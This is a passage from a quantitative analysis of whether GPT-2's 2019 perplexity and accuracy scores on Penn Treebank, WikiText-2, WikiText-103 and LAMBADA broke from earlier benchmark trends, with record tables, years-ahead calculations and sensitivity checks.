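The 20% column applies only if OpenAI used a sliding window. If it used separate blocks, a sliding window would have made GPT-2's lead larger. On Penn Treebank, the uncertainty from stride and de-tokenizers could remove half or more of the estimated years, but the "unknown" marker and the missing punctuation make GPT-2 look worse at predicting newspaper prose than it was. On LAMBADA, even skeptric's much worse score of 16.0 would leave an improvement of 1.83, a sixfold cut in perplexity.

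The effect in years also depends on how fast the record on a benchmark was improving. A 20% difference in scoring would amount to 1.8 years of progress if the record had been improving by 0.1 a year on the log scale, but less than six months if it had been improving by 0.4 a year.

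## The Penn Treebank record before and after GPT-2

Between 2012 and September 2018, researchers cut the record perplexity on Penn Treebank roughly in half, and five months later GPT-2 cut it by another 23%. That put GPT-2 about two years ahead of trend at the average rate of progress since 2012, or almost nine years ahead at the rate over the last ten months of the record before GPT-2, when progress had nearly stopped.

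### The record series

Before neural networks replaced them, the standard language models were n-gram models, which predict the next word from how often short word sequences occur in the training text. A good 5-gram model, which looks at the previous four words, has a perplexity of 141.2 on the Penn Treebank test text. The table lists the main neural-network records that followed. Most of the dates from 2014 onward come from OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on penn treebank word*, an online list of published results.

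| Date | Perplexity | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 92.0 | recurrent network with topic information, mixed with a 5-gram model and a cache |
| 8 September 2014 | 78.4 | large LSTM with dropout |
| 16 December 2015 | 75.2 | dropout inside the network's memory |
| by November 2016 | 66.0 | several processing steps for each word |
| 5 November 2016 | 62.4 | network design found by automated search |
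| 7 August 2017 | 52.8 | stronger regularization and a neural cache |
| 21 September 2017 | 51.1 | dynamic evaluation |
| 10 November 2017 | 47.69 | a more flexible output layer, with dynamic evaluation |
| 18 September 2018 | 46.54 | better representations of rare words, with dynamic evaluation |
| 14 February 2019 | 35.76 | GPT-2, zero-shot |

The table omits a few smaller steps in 2016. It also omits ensembles, which average the predictions of many separately trained models, because GPT-2 is a single model. The 2012 entry is borderline because it combines one neural network with two much simpler models, but later papers list it among the single-model results.

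### Learning from under a million words

In *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, Mikolov and Zweig (2012) gave a recurrent network a running estimate of the topic, based on the previous 50 words, because such networks have trouble learning to retain information for long. The network reached a perplexity of 113.7, compared with 124.7 for a plain recurrent network. Mixing the network's predictions with those of a 5-gram model and a cache lowered the perplexity to 92.0.

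The next problem was overfitting. Penn Treebank's training text is so small that a large network can memorize much of it and then predict new text badly. Methods that discourage this are called regularization. One of the most successful is dropout, which sets a random part of the network's internal values to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

Dropout had worked poorly in recurrent networks because the noise built up as the network passed its memory from word to word. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals applied it only to the connections between layers, not to the memory. Their best LSTM without dropout scored 114.5 and had only 200 units per layer because larger ones overfitted. With dropout they could use 1,500 units per layer, and the score fell to 78.4.

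In *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) applied dropout to the memory as well, by dropping the same values at every word instead of choosing new ones each time. Other teams used a single table of word representations for both reading and predicting words, which left fewer parameters to overfit.

Two records in 2016 came from new network designs. *Recurrent Highway Networks* (Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that processes each word in up to ten steps instead of one. With the number of parameters held fixed, the extra steps improved perplexity from 90.6 to 65.4. The 65.4 was probably never a record, because it comes from a later version of the paper that already lists a better score by Zoph and Le. Zoph and Le give Zilly and colleagues' result as 66.0.

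Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a program to design the recurrent cell, the part of the model that updates its memory at each word. A controller network proposed a design, and the program trained a small model with that cell on Penn Treebank. The lower the model's validation perplexity, the higher the controller's reward. The controller could try up to 15,000 of roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possible designs. A large model using the best design it found had a perplexity of 62.4.

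### Caches and dynamic evaluation

Newspaper articles often repeat words, such as company names, so a model can make better predictions by raising the probability of words it has just seen. A cache does this by mixing the frequencies of recent words into the model's predictions. In Mikolov and Zweig's tests, adding a cache lowered the 5-gram model's perplexity from 141.2 to 125.7.

The August 2017 record also used a cache, this time a neural one. Merity, Keskar and Socher's AWD-LSTM, a heavily regularized LSTM, scored a perplexity of 57.3 without the cache and 52.8 with it.

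Dynamic evaluation goes further and keeps training the model during the test. After the model predicts a stretch of text and receives its score, it adjusts its weights to fit that text before moving on to the next. This is legitimate because the model never learns from a word before predicting it, but it is a different test from one with fixed weights. *genCNN* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2015) traces the method on this benchmark to a 2010 paper by Mikolov and colleagues, and lists an LSTM that improved from 126 to 117 with it.

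By 2017 dynamic evaluation produced larger gains. Krause and colleagues applied it to the AWD-LSTM and improved the model's score from 57.3 to 51.1. Yang and colleagues then replaced the LSTM's output layer with one that mixes several probability distributions over the next word. Their model scored 54.44 with fixed weights and 47.69 with dynamic evaluation.

In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) set the record that OpenAI compared GPT-2 with. They noticed that networks represent rare words very differently from common ones, even when the meanings are close. So they trained a second, small network to tell rare words from common ones by their representations, and trained the language model to make that task harder. This lowered the perplexity of Yang and colleagues' model from 47.69 to 46.54.

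Some sources exclude scores that use these methods. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) excludes both as "post-training techniques" because its subject is network design. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), a researcher's list of results, omits scores that relied on statistics of the test text. GPT-2 used neither method, although it could pick up repeated words from its 1,024-token context window.

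### How much came from tuning

A network's designers choose some settings before training, such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that some of the reported progress came from choosing these settings better. They used an automatic tuner to search for the best settings for each of three kinds of network, and compared the networks at equal size, without caches or dynamic evaluation.

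At 24 million parameters, the recurrent highway network scored 62.2, better than the 65.4 Zilly and colleagues had reported. The cell that Zoph and Le's program had designed scored 59.7, compared with 64.0 in their paper at about the same size. The plain LSTM, by far the oldest of the three designs, beat both with 58.3. Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the inventors of the newer designs had already tuned them more.

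So the two records of 2016 probably owed less to their new designs than they seemed to. Someone with enough computing power and patience might have beaten both with an LSTM. But Melis and colleagues relied on regularization methods developed after 2014, so their result doesn't show that a tuned LSTM could have scored 58.3 that year. Without Gal and Ghahramani's form of dropout, for example, their best LSTM scored 64.5.

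The date of a record therefore partly reflects when somebody put effort into tuning. That is a problem for any rate of progress based on one or two papers, but less of one over six years, because good and bad tuning should partly even out. Melis and colleagues also achieved a small jump without a new idea, beating the best earlier score for a model without a cache or dynamic evaluation by about 7%.

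They also measured the noise by retraining the same model with only the random starting values changed, which shifted its perplexity on Penn Treebank by roughly 0.4. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 between two models was statistically robust. Gong and colleagues improved on Yang and colleagues by 1.15, just above that threshold.

### The calculation

The long window runs from Mikolov and Zweig's 92.0 to Gong and colleagues' 46.54. These scores are reasonably comparable because both systems adapted to the test text, the first with a cache and the second with dynamic evaluation. Mikolov and Zweig's report is dated 2012 without a month, so the calculation uses the middle of that year. The last-year window runs from Yang and colleagues' 47.69 to the same 46.54.

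| Step | Long window, log scale | Long window, raw scale | Last-year window, log scale | Last-year window, raw scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting record | 92.0 | 92.0 | 47.69 | 47.69 |
| Progress from there to 46.54 | 0.681 | 45.46 | 0.0244 | 1.15 |
| Years it took | 6.22 | 6.22 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Previous rate, per year | 0.110 | 7.31 | 0.0286 | 1.35 |
| GPT-2's gain, from 46.54 to 35.76 | 0.263 | 10.78 | 0.263 | 10.78 |
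| Years of progress (gain ÷ rate) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Years since the last record | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Discontinuity in years** | **2.0** | **1.1** | **8.8** | **7.6** |

None of the four answers reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. On the log scale, GPT-2 would have needed a perplexity of about 14.9 with the long window, or 34.6 with the last-year window, which is only 1.2 points better than its actual score. On the raw scale with the long window, no score would have been good enough.

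The month of the 92.0 result from 2012 is missing, but this makes little difference. Dating the result to January or December changes the long-window discontinuity on the log scale to 2.2 or 1.8 years. The scoring settings have a larger effect. If GPT-2's perplexity had been 20% higher, which is about how much changing the stride affected it in Hugging Face's test, the discontinuity would have been 0.3 years with the long window and 2.4 with the short one.

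The choice of earlier records makes the largest difference:

| Earlier records used for the rate | Log scale | Raw scale |
|---|---|---|
| 92.0 (mid-2012) to 46.54 | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 78.4 (September 2014) to 46.54 | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 72.9 (mid-2012, an ensemble) to 46.54 | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 78.4 (September 2014) to 52.38 (August 2018), no caches or dynamic evaluation | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
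| 51.1 (21 September 2017) to 46.54 | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 47.69 (10 November 2017) to 46.54 | 8.8 years | 7.6 years |

Mikolov and Zweig also built the ensemble in the third row, which scored 72.9 by combining their networks with many other models. The best published score in 2012 was therefore already much better than 92.0. Starting from 72.9 makes the earlier trend slower and GPT-2 more surprising. The fourth row compares GPT-2 only with single models with fixed weights and no cache. This is closer to how OpenAI tested GPT-2, and it gives a slightly larger answer than the third row does.

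### Why the last year changes the answer

The last two rows start only 50 days apart, but their answers differ by more than a factor of three. In those 50 days the record fell from 51.1 to 47.69, and over the following ten months it fell by just 1.15 points more. The rate of progress is therefore ordinary if the window includes those 50 days and very slow if it starts right after them.

The record improved fastest in the year up to Yang and colleagues' paper, falling from 62.4 on 5 November 2016 to 47.69 on 10 November 2017. That was a gain of 0.269 on the log scale, slightly more than GPT-2's 0.263. Progress then became about nine times slower. If it had continued at the earlier pace, the record would have been about 34 when OpenAI announced GPT-2, and GPT-2 would not have beaten it.

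Dynamic evaluation explains part of the slowdown. It accounts for about half of the fast year's gain, since Yang and colleagues' model scored 54.44 without it, but a method like this gives most of its benefit when it is first adopted. By 2018 every competitive result used it, so further progress had to come from better models.

The slow rate is also uncertain because it rests on a single improvement of 1.15 points. On the log scale, the last-year answer would have been 14.3 years if Gong and colleagues' score had been 0.4 points worse by chance, and 6.2 years if it had been 0.4 points better. Noise of the size that Melis and colleagues measured could therefore put GPT-2 above the ten-year threshold or well below it.

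A record that OpenAI seems to have missed adds to the doubt. *Gradual Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Aharoni, Rattner and Permuter, 2017) trained Yang and colleagues' model one layer at a time, letting each stage settle before adding the next. With dynamic evaluation it scored 46.34, slightly better than Gong and colleagues' 46.54. OpenCodePapers dates the paper to August 2017, when its first version appeared, but the score must be later because it builds on work from November. The paper doesn't mention Gong and colleagues' result, so the score probably came out before theirs.

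If it did, the record stood at 46.34 for some time before GPT-2, and the 46.54 was never a record. If the 46.34 was published six months after Yang and colleagues' paper, the last-year answer on the log scale would fall from 8.8 years to 3.8. If it appeared only in September 2018, the answer would be 7.3 years. The long-window answer would fall much less, from 2.0 to about 1.5 years in the six-month case.

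The long window is therefore the better basis for a single figure, but it hides a real change of pace. Benchmark results after GPT-2 help show whether the slow year was an accident.

### After GPT-2

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that scored 20.5 on Penn Treebank, again zero-shot. On the log scale that was a gain of 0.556 over GPT-2 in 15 months, twice GPT-2's own gain. At the average rate of improvement from 2012 to 2018, the record would have reached GPT-2's score in early 2021 and GPT-3's in early 2026.

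Models trained only on Penn Treebank did not come close to either. The best of them in OpenCodePapers' list, the Mogrifier LSTM with dynamic evaluation, scored 44.9 in September 2019. In November 2023, nearly five years after GPT-2, Herel and Mikolov (2023) tried to set a new record for such models in *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling*. They retrained seven models, including LSTMs, a Transformer and a 5-gram model, and a weighted average of the models' predictions scored 47.31.

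That ensemble isn't directly comparable with the 44.9 because it did not use caches or dynamic evaluation, which some of the models' code did not support. It is fairer to compare it with an ensemble of five LSTMs from August 2018, which scored 47.17. The strongest single model in Herel and Mikolov's ensemble, at 52.38, was also from August 2018. On this evidence, five years of work had produced almost no improvement.

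One explanation is that researchers had stopped working on the benchmark. Apart from GPT-2, GPT-3 and one model first trained on other text, OpenCodePapers lists nine papers with Penn Treebank scores from 2019, but only three from the next four years. The list may be incomplete for the later years, but the drop is steep. Herel and Mikolov say the field had become hard to enter because many of the top models were too large and expensive for universities to explore, and published code often didn't work as advertised. On small benchmarks, the best results combined several tricks, so a newcomer with one good idea had trouble showing that it helped.

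But progress had already slowed in late 2017, more than a year before GPT-2, even though many people were still trying. OpenCodePapers lists eight papers from 2018 and nine from 2019, and together they lowered the single-model record only from 47.69 to 44.9. Newer designs did not help much either. In Herel and Mikolov's tests, a 2023 recurrent network scored 57.18 on its own, worse than the 54.00 they got from Yang and colleagues' 2017 design.

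This line of work probably stalled before researchers left it, and GPT-2 and its successors gave them a good reason to leave. A model can learn only so much English from a training text of under a million words, and by 2018 models using regularization and dynamic evaluation had probably learned most of what the text could teach them.

That makes the slow rate more believable than it looked in February 2019. From November 2017 to September 2019, the record for models trained only on Penn Treebank improved by 0.033 a year on the log scale. This rate is based on a fall of 2.8 points, well beyond the noise. At that rate, GPT-2 was 7.5 years ahead. The calculation uses scores published after GPT-2, which AI Impacts' method excludes, but the result is close to the last-year answer and still short of ten years.

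## The two WikiText benchmarks and their different answers

GPT-2 scored 18.34 on WikiText-2 and 17.48 on WikiText-103, which use the same 60 Wikipedia articles as test text. On WikiText-2 it was between seven months and 16 years ahead of trend, depending on the scale and the window. On WikiText-103 it was within about two weeks of the trend in every version of the calculation.

GPT-2 predicted the articles about equally well in both tests, but the record it had to beat was much weaker on WikiText-2 (a perplexity of 39.14) than on WikiText-103 (18.3), where competing models had far more training text.

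### Why there are two versions

Collections larger than Penn Treebank already existed when Merity and colleagues built WikiText, but some had restrictive licenses and others had shuffled sentences. WikiText-2 has the same file format as Penn Treebank, so researchers could switch to it without changing their software. About two-thirds of its vocabulary is words too rare for Penn Treebank's 10,000-word vocabulary. WikiText-103 is for larger experiments.

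Both versions have the same test articles, so comparing their scores shows how much the extra training text helps, apart from the small effect of the "unknown" marker.

### The WikiText-2 record

The same few teams set most of the records on WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, often in the same papers:

| Date | Perplexity | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2016 | 80.8 | LSTM that can copy recent words |
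| 13 December 2016 | 68.9 | LSTM with a neural cache |
| 7 August 2017 | 52.0 | AWD-LSTM with a neural cache |
| 21 September 2017 | 44.3 | AWD-LSTM with dynamic evaluation |
| 10 November 2017 | 40.68 | more flexible output layer, with dynamic evaluation |
| 18 September 2018 | 39.14 | better representations of rare words, with dynamic evaluation |
| 14 February 2019 | 18.34 | GPT-2, zero-shot |

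The first record came from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Merity and colleagues' model combines two predictions, one from an ordinary LSTM and one from a pointer that selects from the last 100 words. The model can therefore copy an unusual surname that an article has just introduced, even if the name rarely appeared in training. Without the pointer, the LSTM scored 100.9.

That first record was fairly easy to beat, and it fell by 15% within eleven weeks. Merity and colleagues had reused the settings that worked best on Penn Treebank, and a larger LSTM they wanted as a baseline didn't fit in their graphics card's memory.

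Progress on WikiText-2 was also much faster than on Penn Treebank. On Penn Treebank, Merity and colleagues' model scored 70.9 and Gong and colleagues' model scored 46.54 two years later, an improvement of 0.42 on the log scale. On WikiText-2, the score improved by 0.72 between the same two models. Caches and dynamic evaluation probably explain much of the difference, since a long encyclopedia article often repeats the same names.

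### Between seven months and 16 years

GPT-2 improved the WikiText-2 record by 0.758 on the log scale, slightly more than all earlier progress since the benchmark's release (0.725). The discontinuity is still only 1.7 years with the long window, because that earlier progress had taken two years.

| Step | Long window, log scale | Long window, raw scale | Last-year window, log scale | Last-year window, raw scale |
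|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting record | 80.8 | 80.8 | 40.68 | 40.68 |
| Progress from there to 39.14 | 0.725 | 41.66 | 0.0386 | 1.54 |
| Years it took | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Previous rate, per year | 0.367 | 21.1 | 0.0452 | 1.80 |
| GPT-2's gain, from 39.14 to 18.34 | 0.758 | 20.80 | 0.758 | 20.80 |
| Years of progress (gain ÷ rate) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 11.5 |
| Years since the last record | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
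| **Discontinuity in years** | **1.7** | **0.6** | **16.4** | **11.1** |

The record would have reached GPT-2's score in October 2020 at the long-window rate on the log scale, and in mid-2035 at the last-year rate.

Both last-year answers pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but none of the main Penn Treebank answers do. On the log scale, any perplexity below about 24.5 would have been enough to pass it. Even the 345-million-parameter model, at 22.76, was 11.6 years ahead.

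GPT-2's score therefore leaves plenty of room for error. Its perplexity could have been a third higher without bringing the log-scale answer below ten years, and the doubts about stride discussed earlier amount to only about 20%. Random variation in the last record isn't enough to change the verdict on the log scale either. If Gong and colleagues' score had been 0.4 points better or worse, about the variation that Melis and colleagues measured on Penn Treebank, the answer would have been 12.7 or 22.7 years. (On the raw scale it would have been 8.6 or 15.5.)

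The starting record is a much bigger problem:

| Earlier records used for the rate | Log scale | Raw scale |
|---|---|---|
| 80.8 (26 September 2016) to 39.14 | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| 68.9 (13 December 2016) to 39.14 | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 52.0 (7 August 2017) to 39.14 | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 44.3 (21 September 2017) to 39.14 | 5.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 40.68 (10 November 2017) to 39.14 | 16.4 years | 11.1 years |

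Starting the window 50 days earlier, on 21 September 2017, cuts the log-scale answer from 16.4 years to 5.7, a large change like the one on Penn Treebank. The earlier start also makes the window closer to a full year than the ten-month window that gives 16.4, so there is no good reason to prefer the larger figure. Only one of the five starting points produces a ten-year discontinuity, and the rate of progress from that starting point depends on a single improvement of less than 4%.

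One small improvement in ten months hardly establishes a trend, so the result is not robust in AI Impacts' sense. The slowdown was probably real, as on Penn Treebank, but the two benchmarks are not independent evidence of it because the same two papers set the last year's rate of progress on both.

The 1.7-year estimate is a better summary, although the weak first record may make it slightly too low. A 1.7-year lead is large for a benchmark less than two and a half years old.

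### The WikiText-103 record

WikiText-103 had fewer records before GPT-2, and some of them are hard to date:

| Date | Perplexity | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2016 | 40.8 | LSTM with a neural cache |
| 2017 | 37.2 | 14-layer convolutional network |
| March 2018 | 33.0 | faster type of recurrent network |
| 27 March 2018 | 29.2 | LSTM with quick learning of rare words, a cache and adaptation to the test text |
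| 28 September 2018 | 20.51 | Transformer with adaptive inputs |
| 9 January 2019 | 18.3 | Transformer-XL |
| 14 February 2019 | 17.48 | GPT-2, zero-shot |

The 37.2 comes from a later version of *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues), which other papers cite as 2017. The first version, from 23 December 2016, reports only 44.9. It calls this a new state of the art because it compares the score with that of a plain LSTM, 48.7. The same LSTM with a cache had reached 40.8 ten days earlier.

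Two more records followed in March 2018. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) reports 33.0 for a recurrent network that trained in 12 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). *Fast Parametric Learning with Activation Memorization*, by Rae, Dyer and colleagues (2018), then improved the record to 29.2. A network needs many examples to learn a word, but most words in a vocabulary of 267,735 are rare. To address this, the method copies part of the network's current internal state directly into a rare word's output weights when that word occurs in training. Once the word has occurred 500 times, ordinary training takes over.

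This lowered the LSTM's perplexity from 36.4 to 34.3. All of the gain came from less common words. For words that occurred fewer than 100 times in training, perplexity fell from about 9,700 to 5,200, while for the most common words it stayed at 12.1. A cache and a second method of adapting to the test text lowered the overall perplexity to 29.2.

### The larger jump, five months before GPT-2

In September 2018, *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018) lowered the record from 29.2 to 20.51. It used a Transformer with 247 million parameters and no cache or dynamic evaluation. Its new idea was to represent common words with more numbers than rare ones. Each of the 20,000 most common words gets 1,024 numbers, the next 40,000 get 256 each, and the remaining 200,000 or so get 64 each. This saves parameters and makes the model less likely to overfit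 the few examples it has of each rare word.

Most of the improvement did not depend on this idea. A version with equally detailed inputs for all words scored 22.18, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gain over 29.2 on the log scale. The Transformer design, Baevski and Auli's training method and, to some extent, computing power presumably account for that part. Their best model trained for 30 hours on eight GPUs, about 20 times as many GPU-hours as the 33.0 model had needed six months earlier.

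The jump can be calculated the same way as GPT-2's. The record perplexity had fallen from 40.8 to 29.2 in 1.28 years, which lowered its natural log by 0.335, or 0.261 a year. Baevski and Auli lowered the log by another 0.353, which is 1.4 years of progress at that rate. Half a year had passed since the last record, so the discontinuity is 0.8 years on the log scale and 0.5 years on the raw scale.

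The discontinuity is larger if we compare only models that did not adapt to the test text. The previous record is then 33.0 instead of 29.2. This makes the discontinuity 1.0 years if the trend starts from the LSTM's 48.7, or 1.4 years if it starts from Dauphin and colleagues' 44.9. A rate of progress calculated from the last year alone would not mean much here, because the month of the 37.2 score is uncertain and the next two records came within weeks of each other.

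This estimate depends heavily on how papers with several versions are dated. A later version of Baevski and Auli's model scored 18.7, and many papers quote that figure. Using that score with the first version's date, and dating the 37.2 to December 2016, would increase the discontinuity from 0.8 to 1.8 years. The January 2019 Transformer-XL paper still gives the earlier score, rounded to 20.5.

### Transformer-XL

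*Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) set the last record before GPT-2. Ordinary Transformers lose context at the start of each segment of text, in both training and testing, and *Transformer-XL* addressed this problem.

Transformer-XL stores the internal values it computed for one segment of text and reuses them when it processes the next. Each layer uses the previous segment's values from the layer below, so each additional layer lets the model draw on text from further back. Training doesn't backpropagate through the stored values, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

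Reusing them makes word order ambiguous, because a Transformer normally numbers positions from the start of each segment. The third word of the old segment and the third word of the new one would get the same number. Dai and colleagues therefore encode the distance between two words instead of each word's position.

By their measure, the model used about 900 words of context on WikiText-103, compared with 500 for recurrent networks and 128 for an ordinary Transformer. With 151 million parameters, it scored 24.0, while the March 2018 recurrent network of the same size had scored 33.0. A version with 257 million parameters scored 18.3.

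The design gave no such advantage on Penn Treebank. Transformer-XL scored 54.5 there, about the same as the 54.44 that Yang and colleagues' recurrent network reached in 2017 without dynamic evaluation. The new designs seem to have needed more text than Penn Treebank contains, which helps explain why recurrent networks still held the records on the two small benchmarks in February 2019.

### GPT-2 arrives on schedule

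Between December 2016 and January 2019, the WikiText-103 record improved by 0.387 a year on the log scale. GPT-2 improved the record by another 0.046, which is 43 days of progress at that rate. GPT-2 came out 36 days after Transformer-XL, so it was one week ahead of trend.

| Earlier records used for the rate | Log scale | Raw scale |
|---|---|---|
| 40.8 (13 December 2016) to 18.3 | 7 days early | 8 days late |
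| 29.2 (27 March 2018) to 18.3 | 8 days late | 14 days late |

The choice of trend period barely matters here, because the gain was so small and the record was falling quickly in both periods. The scoring method matters more, since GPT-2 would not have set a record with somewhat less favorable settings. If instead OpenAI scored it in separate blocks, and a sliding window would have lowered its perplexity by a sixth, the discontinuity would still have been only half a year.

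GPT-2 would have stood out more a few months earlier, before Baevski and Auli and then Dai and colleagues set records with Transformers. Its score would have been a discontinuity of 1.1 years against the March 2018 record perplexity of 29.2, but those two records already accounted for most of the improvement.

### Same articles, different competition

The scores on the shared test articles show what the extra training text was worth:

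| Model | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with a neural cache (December 2016) | 68.9 | 40.8 |
| Best result before GPT-2 | 39.14 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 | 18.34 | 17.48 |

The LSTM in the first row best shows the effect of training text, since both its scores come from the same method. Its perplexity was 41% lower with the larger training set, a difference of 0.52 on the log scale. The two records before GPT-2 differed by more, 0.76, but the WikiText-103 record holder was also a newer kind of model.

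That gap of 0.76 is almost exactly the size of GPT-2's lead on WikiText-2. If someone had trained Transformer-XL on WikiText-103 and adapted it to WikiText-2's smaller vocabulary, it could probably have predicted the WikiText-2 test articles about as well as GPT-2, a month earlier. But researchers would not have counted this as a normal WikiText-2 record, because models were supposed to learn from that benchmark's own two million words. The WikiText-2 discontinuity therefore overstates how much better GPT-2 was than existing models at predicting Wikipedia.

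GPT-2's result is still notable because it matched Transformer-XL with less relevant training data. Transformer-XL had trained on more than 28,000 articles of the same kind as the test articles, whereas Radford and colleagues had removed Wikipedia from WebText. A measure of years ahead on WikiText-103 doesn't reflect this difference, since it is based only on the score.

### How long the record lasted

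GPT-2 held the WikiText-103 record for about two months. In April 2019, *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause et al., 2019) applied dynamic evaluation to Transformer-XL and lowered its perplexity from 18.3 to 16.4. That gain was more than twice GPT-2's and required no additional training text before evaluation.

By June, a model with fixed weights had also narrowly passed GPT-2. *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019) reports 17.4 after further training of Transformer-XL, in which the first 14 layers learned to anticipate the next phrase and the last four predicted the next word.

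The next big drop came from a larger model of the same type as GPT-2. *Megatron-LM*, which NVIDIA published in September 2019, describes a way to split one model across many GPUs. Its largest model had 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, and scored 10.81. NVIDIA and OpenAI both used the benchmark's original word count to calculate their scores, so the two are comparable in that respect. But NVIDIA's training data, unlike GPT-2's, included Wikipedia, apart from the test articles.

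Megatron-LM was a discontinuity of 0.7 years on the log scale and 0.1 years on the raw scale, measured against the perplexity of 16.4 and the trend since December 2016. Both figures are larger than GPT-2's on this benchmark. Megatron-LM's perplexity was 38% lower than GPT-2's, only seven months later.

Models trained only on WikiText-103 improved far more slowly after that. *Segatron* (April 2020) reached a perplexity of 17.1 by giving a Transformer-XL model information about which sentence and paragraph each word belonged to. *GNN-LM* (October 2021) started from Baevski and Auli's model, which scored 18.7, and added a way to look up similar passages in the training text during prediction. Combining two such methods lowered perplexity to 14.8. The paper calls this a new state of the art. Megatron-LM had scored 10.81 two years before, so the paper was evidently comparing only models trained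 on the benchmark's own text.

From Transformer-XL's perplexity of 18.3 to that 14.8, progress on WikiText-103 averaged 0.077 a year on the log scale, one-fifth of the rate before GPT-2. Progress on Penn Treebank had slowed in a similar way more than a year before GPT-2, but the WikiText-103 record was still falling fast when GPT-2 came out and slowed only afterwards.

Researchers still train small models on WikiText-103 to compare designs. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025), for example, uses it to test ways of encoding word order in a 16-layer model based on the Transformer-XL code.

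## LAMBADA, where perplexity and accuracy disagree

GPT-2's largest gain in perplexity came on LAMBADA, where it scored 8.63 against a cited best of 99.8. Its gain in accuracy, the share of passages where a model's first choice for the last word is right, was small. It raised the best score from 59.23% to 63.24%, which equals two to six months of progress. The perplexity gain can't sensibly be converted into years, because estimates from earlier scores range from GPT-2 being two years late to 147 years early.

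### A test built to defeat language models

Paperno and colleagues kept only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In one passage, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery each make a remark about a craftsman. The final sentence adds that the man was also Polish, and the reader has to name the speaker. Heather and Flannery have just spoken, so the answer is Gabriel. In another, someone eats toast and fruit under a tree, enjoying even the water, and the missing word is "coffee", which the breakfast lacked.

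The Gabriel passage is the more typical, because nearly half the answers are names and more than 80% of answers appear earlier in the passage. Before human readers helped select the passages, fewer than 15% contained the answer earlier in the text.

For comparison, Paperno and colleagues also drew about 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels:

| Method | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | Unfiltered accuracy | Unfiltered perplexity |
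|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random capitalized word from the passage | 7.3% | – | 0% | – |
| n-gram model | 0.1% | 3,125 | 19.1% | 285 |
| n-gram model with a cache | 0.1% | 768 | 19.1% | 270 |
| LSTM | 0% | 5,357 | 21.9% | 149 |
| Memory network | 0% | 16,318 | 8.5% | 566 |

Models that got a fifth of ordinary passages right got almost none of the LAMBADA passages right, and picking a capitalized word at random beat them all. Adding the cache to the n-gram model cut its perplexity by three-quarters without changing its accuracy, because the model gave the right word a much higher probability but still ranked another word first.

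Paperno and colleagues considered accuracy the main measure, because people can name the missing word exactly and a good model should too. They also reported perplexity, mainly because the accuracies were all close to zero.

### Perplexity: a few scores and no trend

OpenAI attributed the previous record perplexity of 99.8 to *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016), but that paper reports 138 on LAMBADA's development (validation) passages. The results printed beside that figure are for text8, where the same method scored 99.9, so the 99.8 is probably a mistake. If 138 is correct, GPT-2 cut perplexity by a factor of 16, and its gain on the log scale was 2.77 instead of the 2.45 given earlier.

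Grave and colleagues' plain LSTM had a perplexity of 4,088, and adding a neural cache lowered this to 138. The cache helped because the answer is usually somewhere in the passage. Suppose a model spread 80% of its probability evenly over the passage's 75 or so tokens and the rest over a vocabulary of 60,000 words. It would ignore the passage's meaning, but its perplexity would be about 370, lower than that of any model Paperno and colleagues tested.

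OpenAI's comparison leaves out another perplexity result, from *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018), which tested a Transformer that applies the same layer to a passage repeatedly and can stop sooner for some words than for others. Its perplexity was 134 on the development passages and 142 on the test passages. These figures are from the paper's March 2019 version, which came out after GPT-2, but they were probably public earlier, because the 19% accuracy that Radford and colleagues quote from the paper belongs to the same model.

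An ordinary Transformer in the same tests had a perplexity of 7,321, about 50 times worse. On unfiltered passages the two models were close, at 142 and 130. LAMBADA perplexity can therefore change greatly while a model's general ability to predict text hardly changes.

The series technically meets AI Impacts' minimum of two earlier records, so the formula does give answers. These take the middle of July 2018 as the date of Dehghani and colleagues' score:

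| Earlier records used for the rate | Log scale | Raw scale |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (June 2016) to 99.8 (December 2016) | 1.6 years late | 2.1 years late |
| 768 (June 2016) to 138 (December 2016) | 1.4 years late | 2.1 years late |
| 768 (June 2016) to 134 (July 2018) | 2.7 years early | 0.2 years late |
| 138 (December 2016) to 134 (July 2018) | 147 years early | 49 years early |

In the second row, perplexity fell from 768 to 138 in under six months, a rate of 3.56 natural-log units a year. At that rate, GPT-2's gain of 2.77 equals about nine months of progress. But more than two years had passed since the last record, so GPT-2 reached its score later than it would have at that rate.

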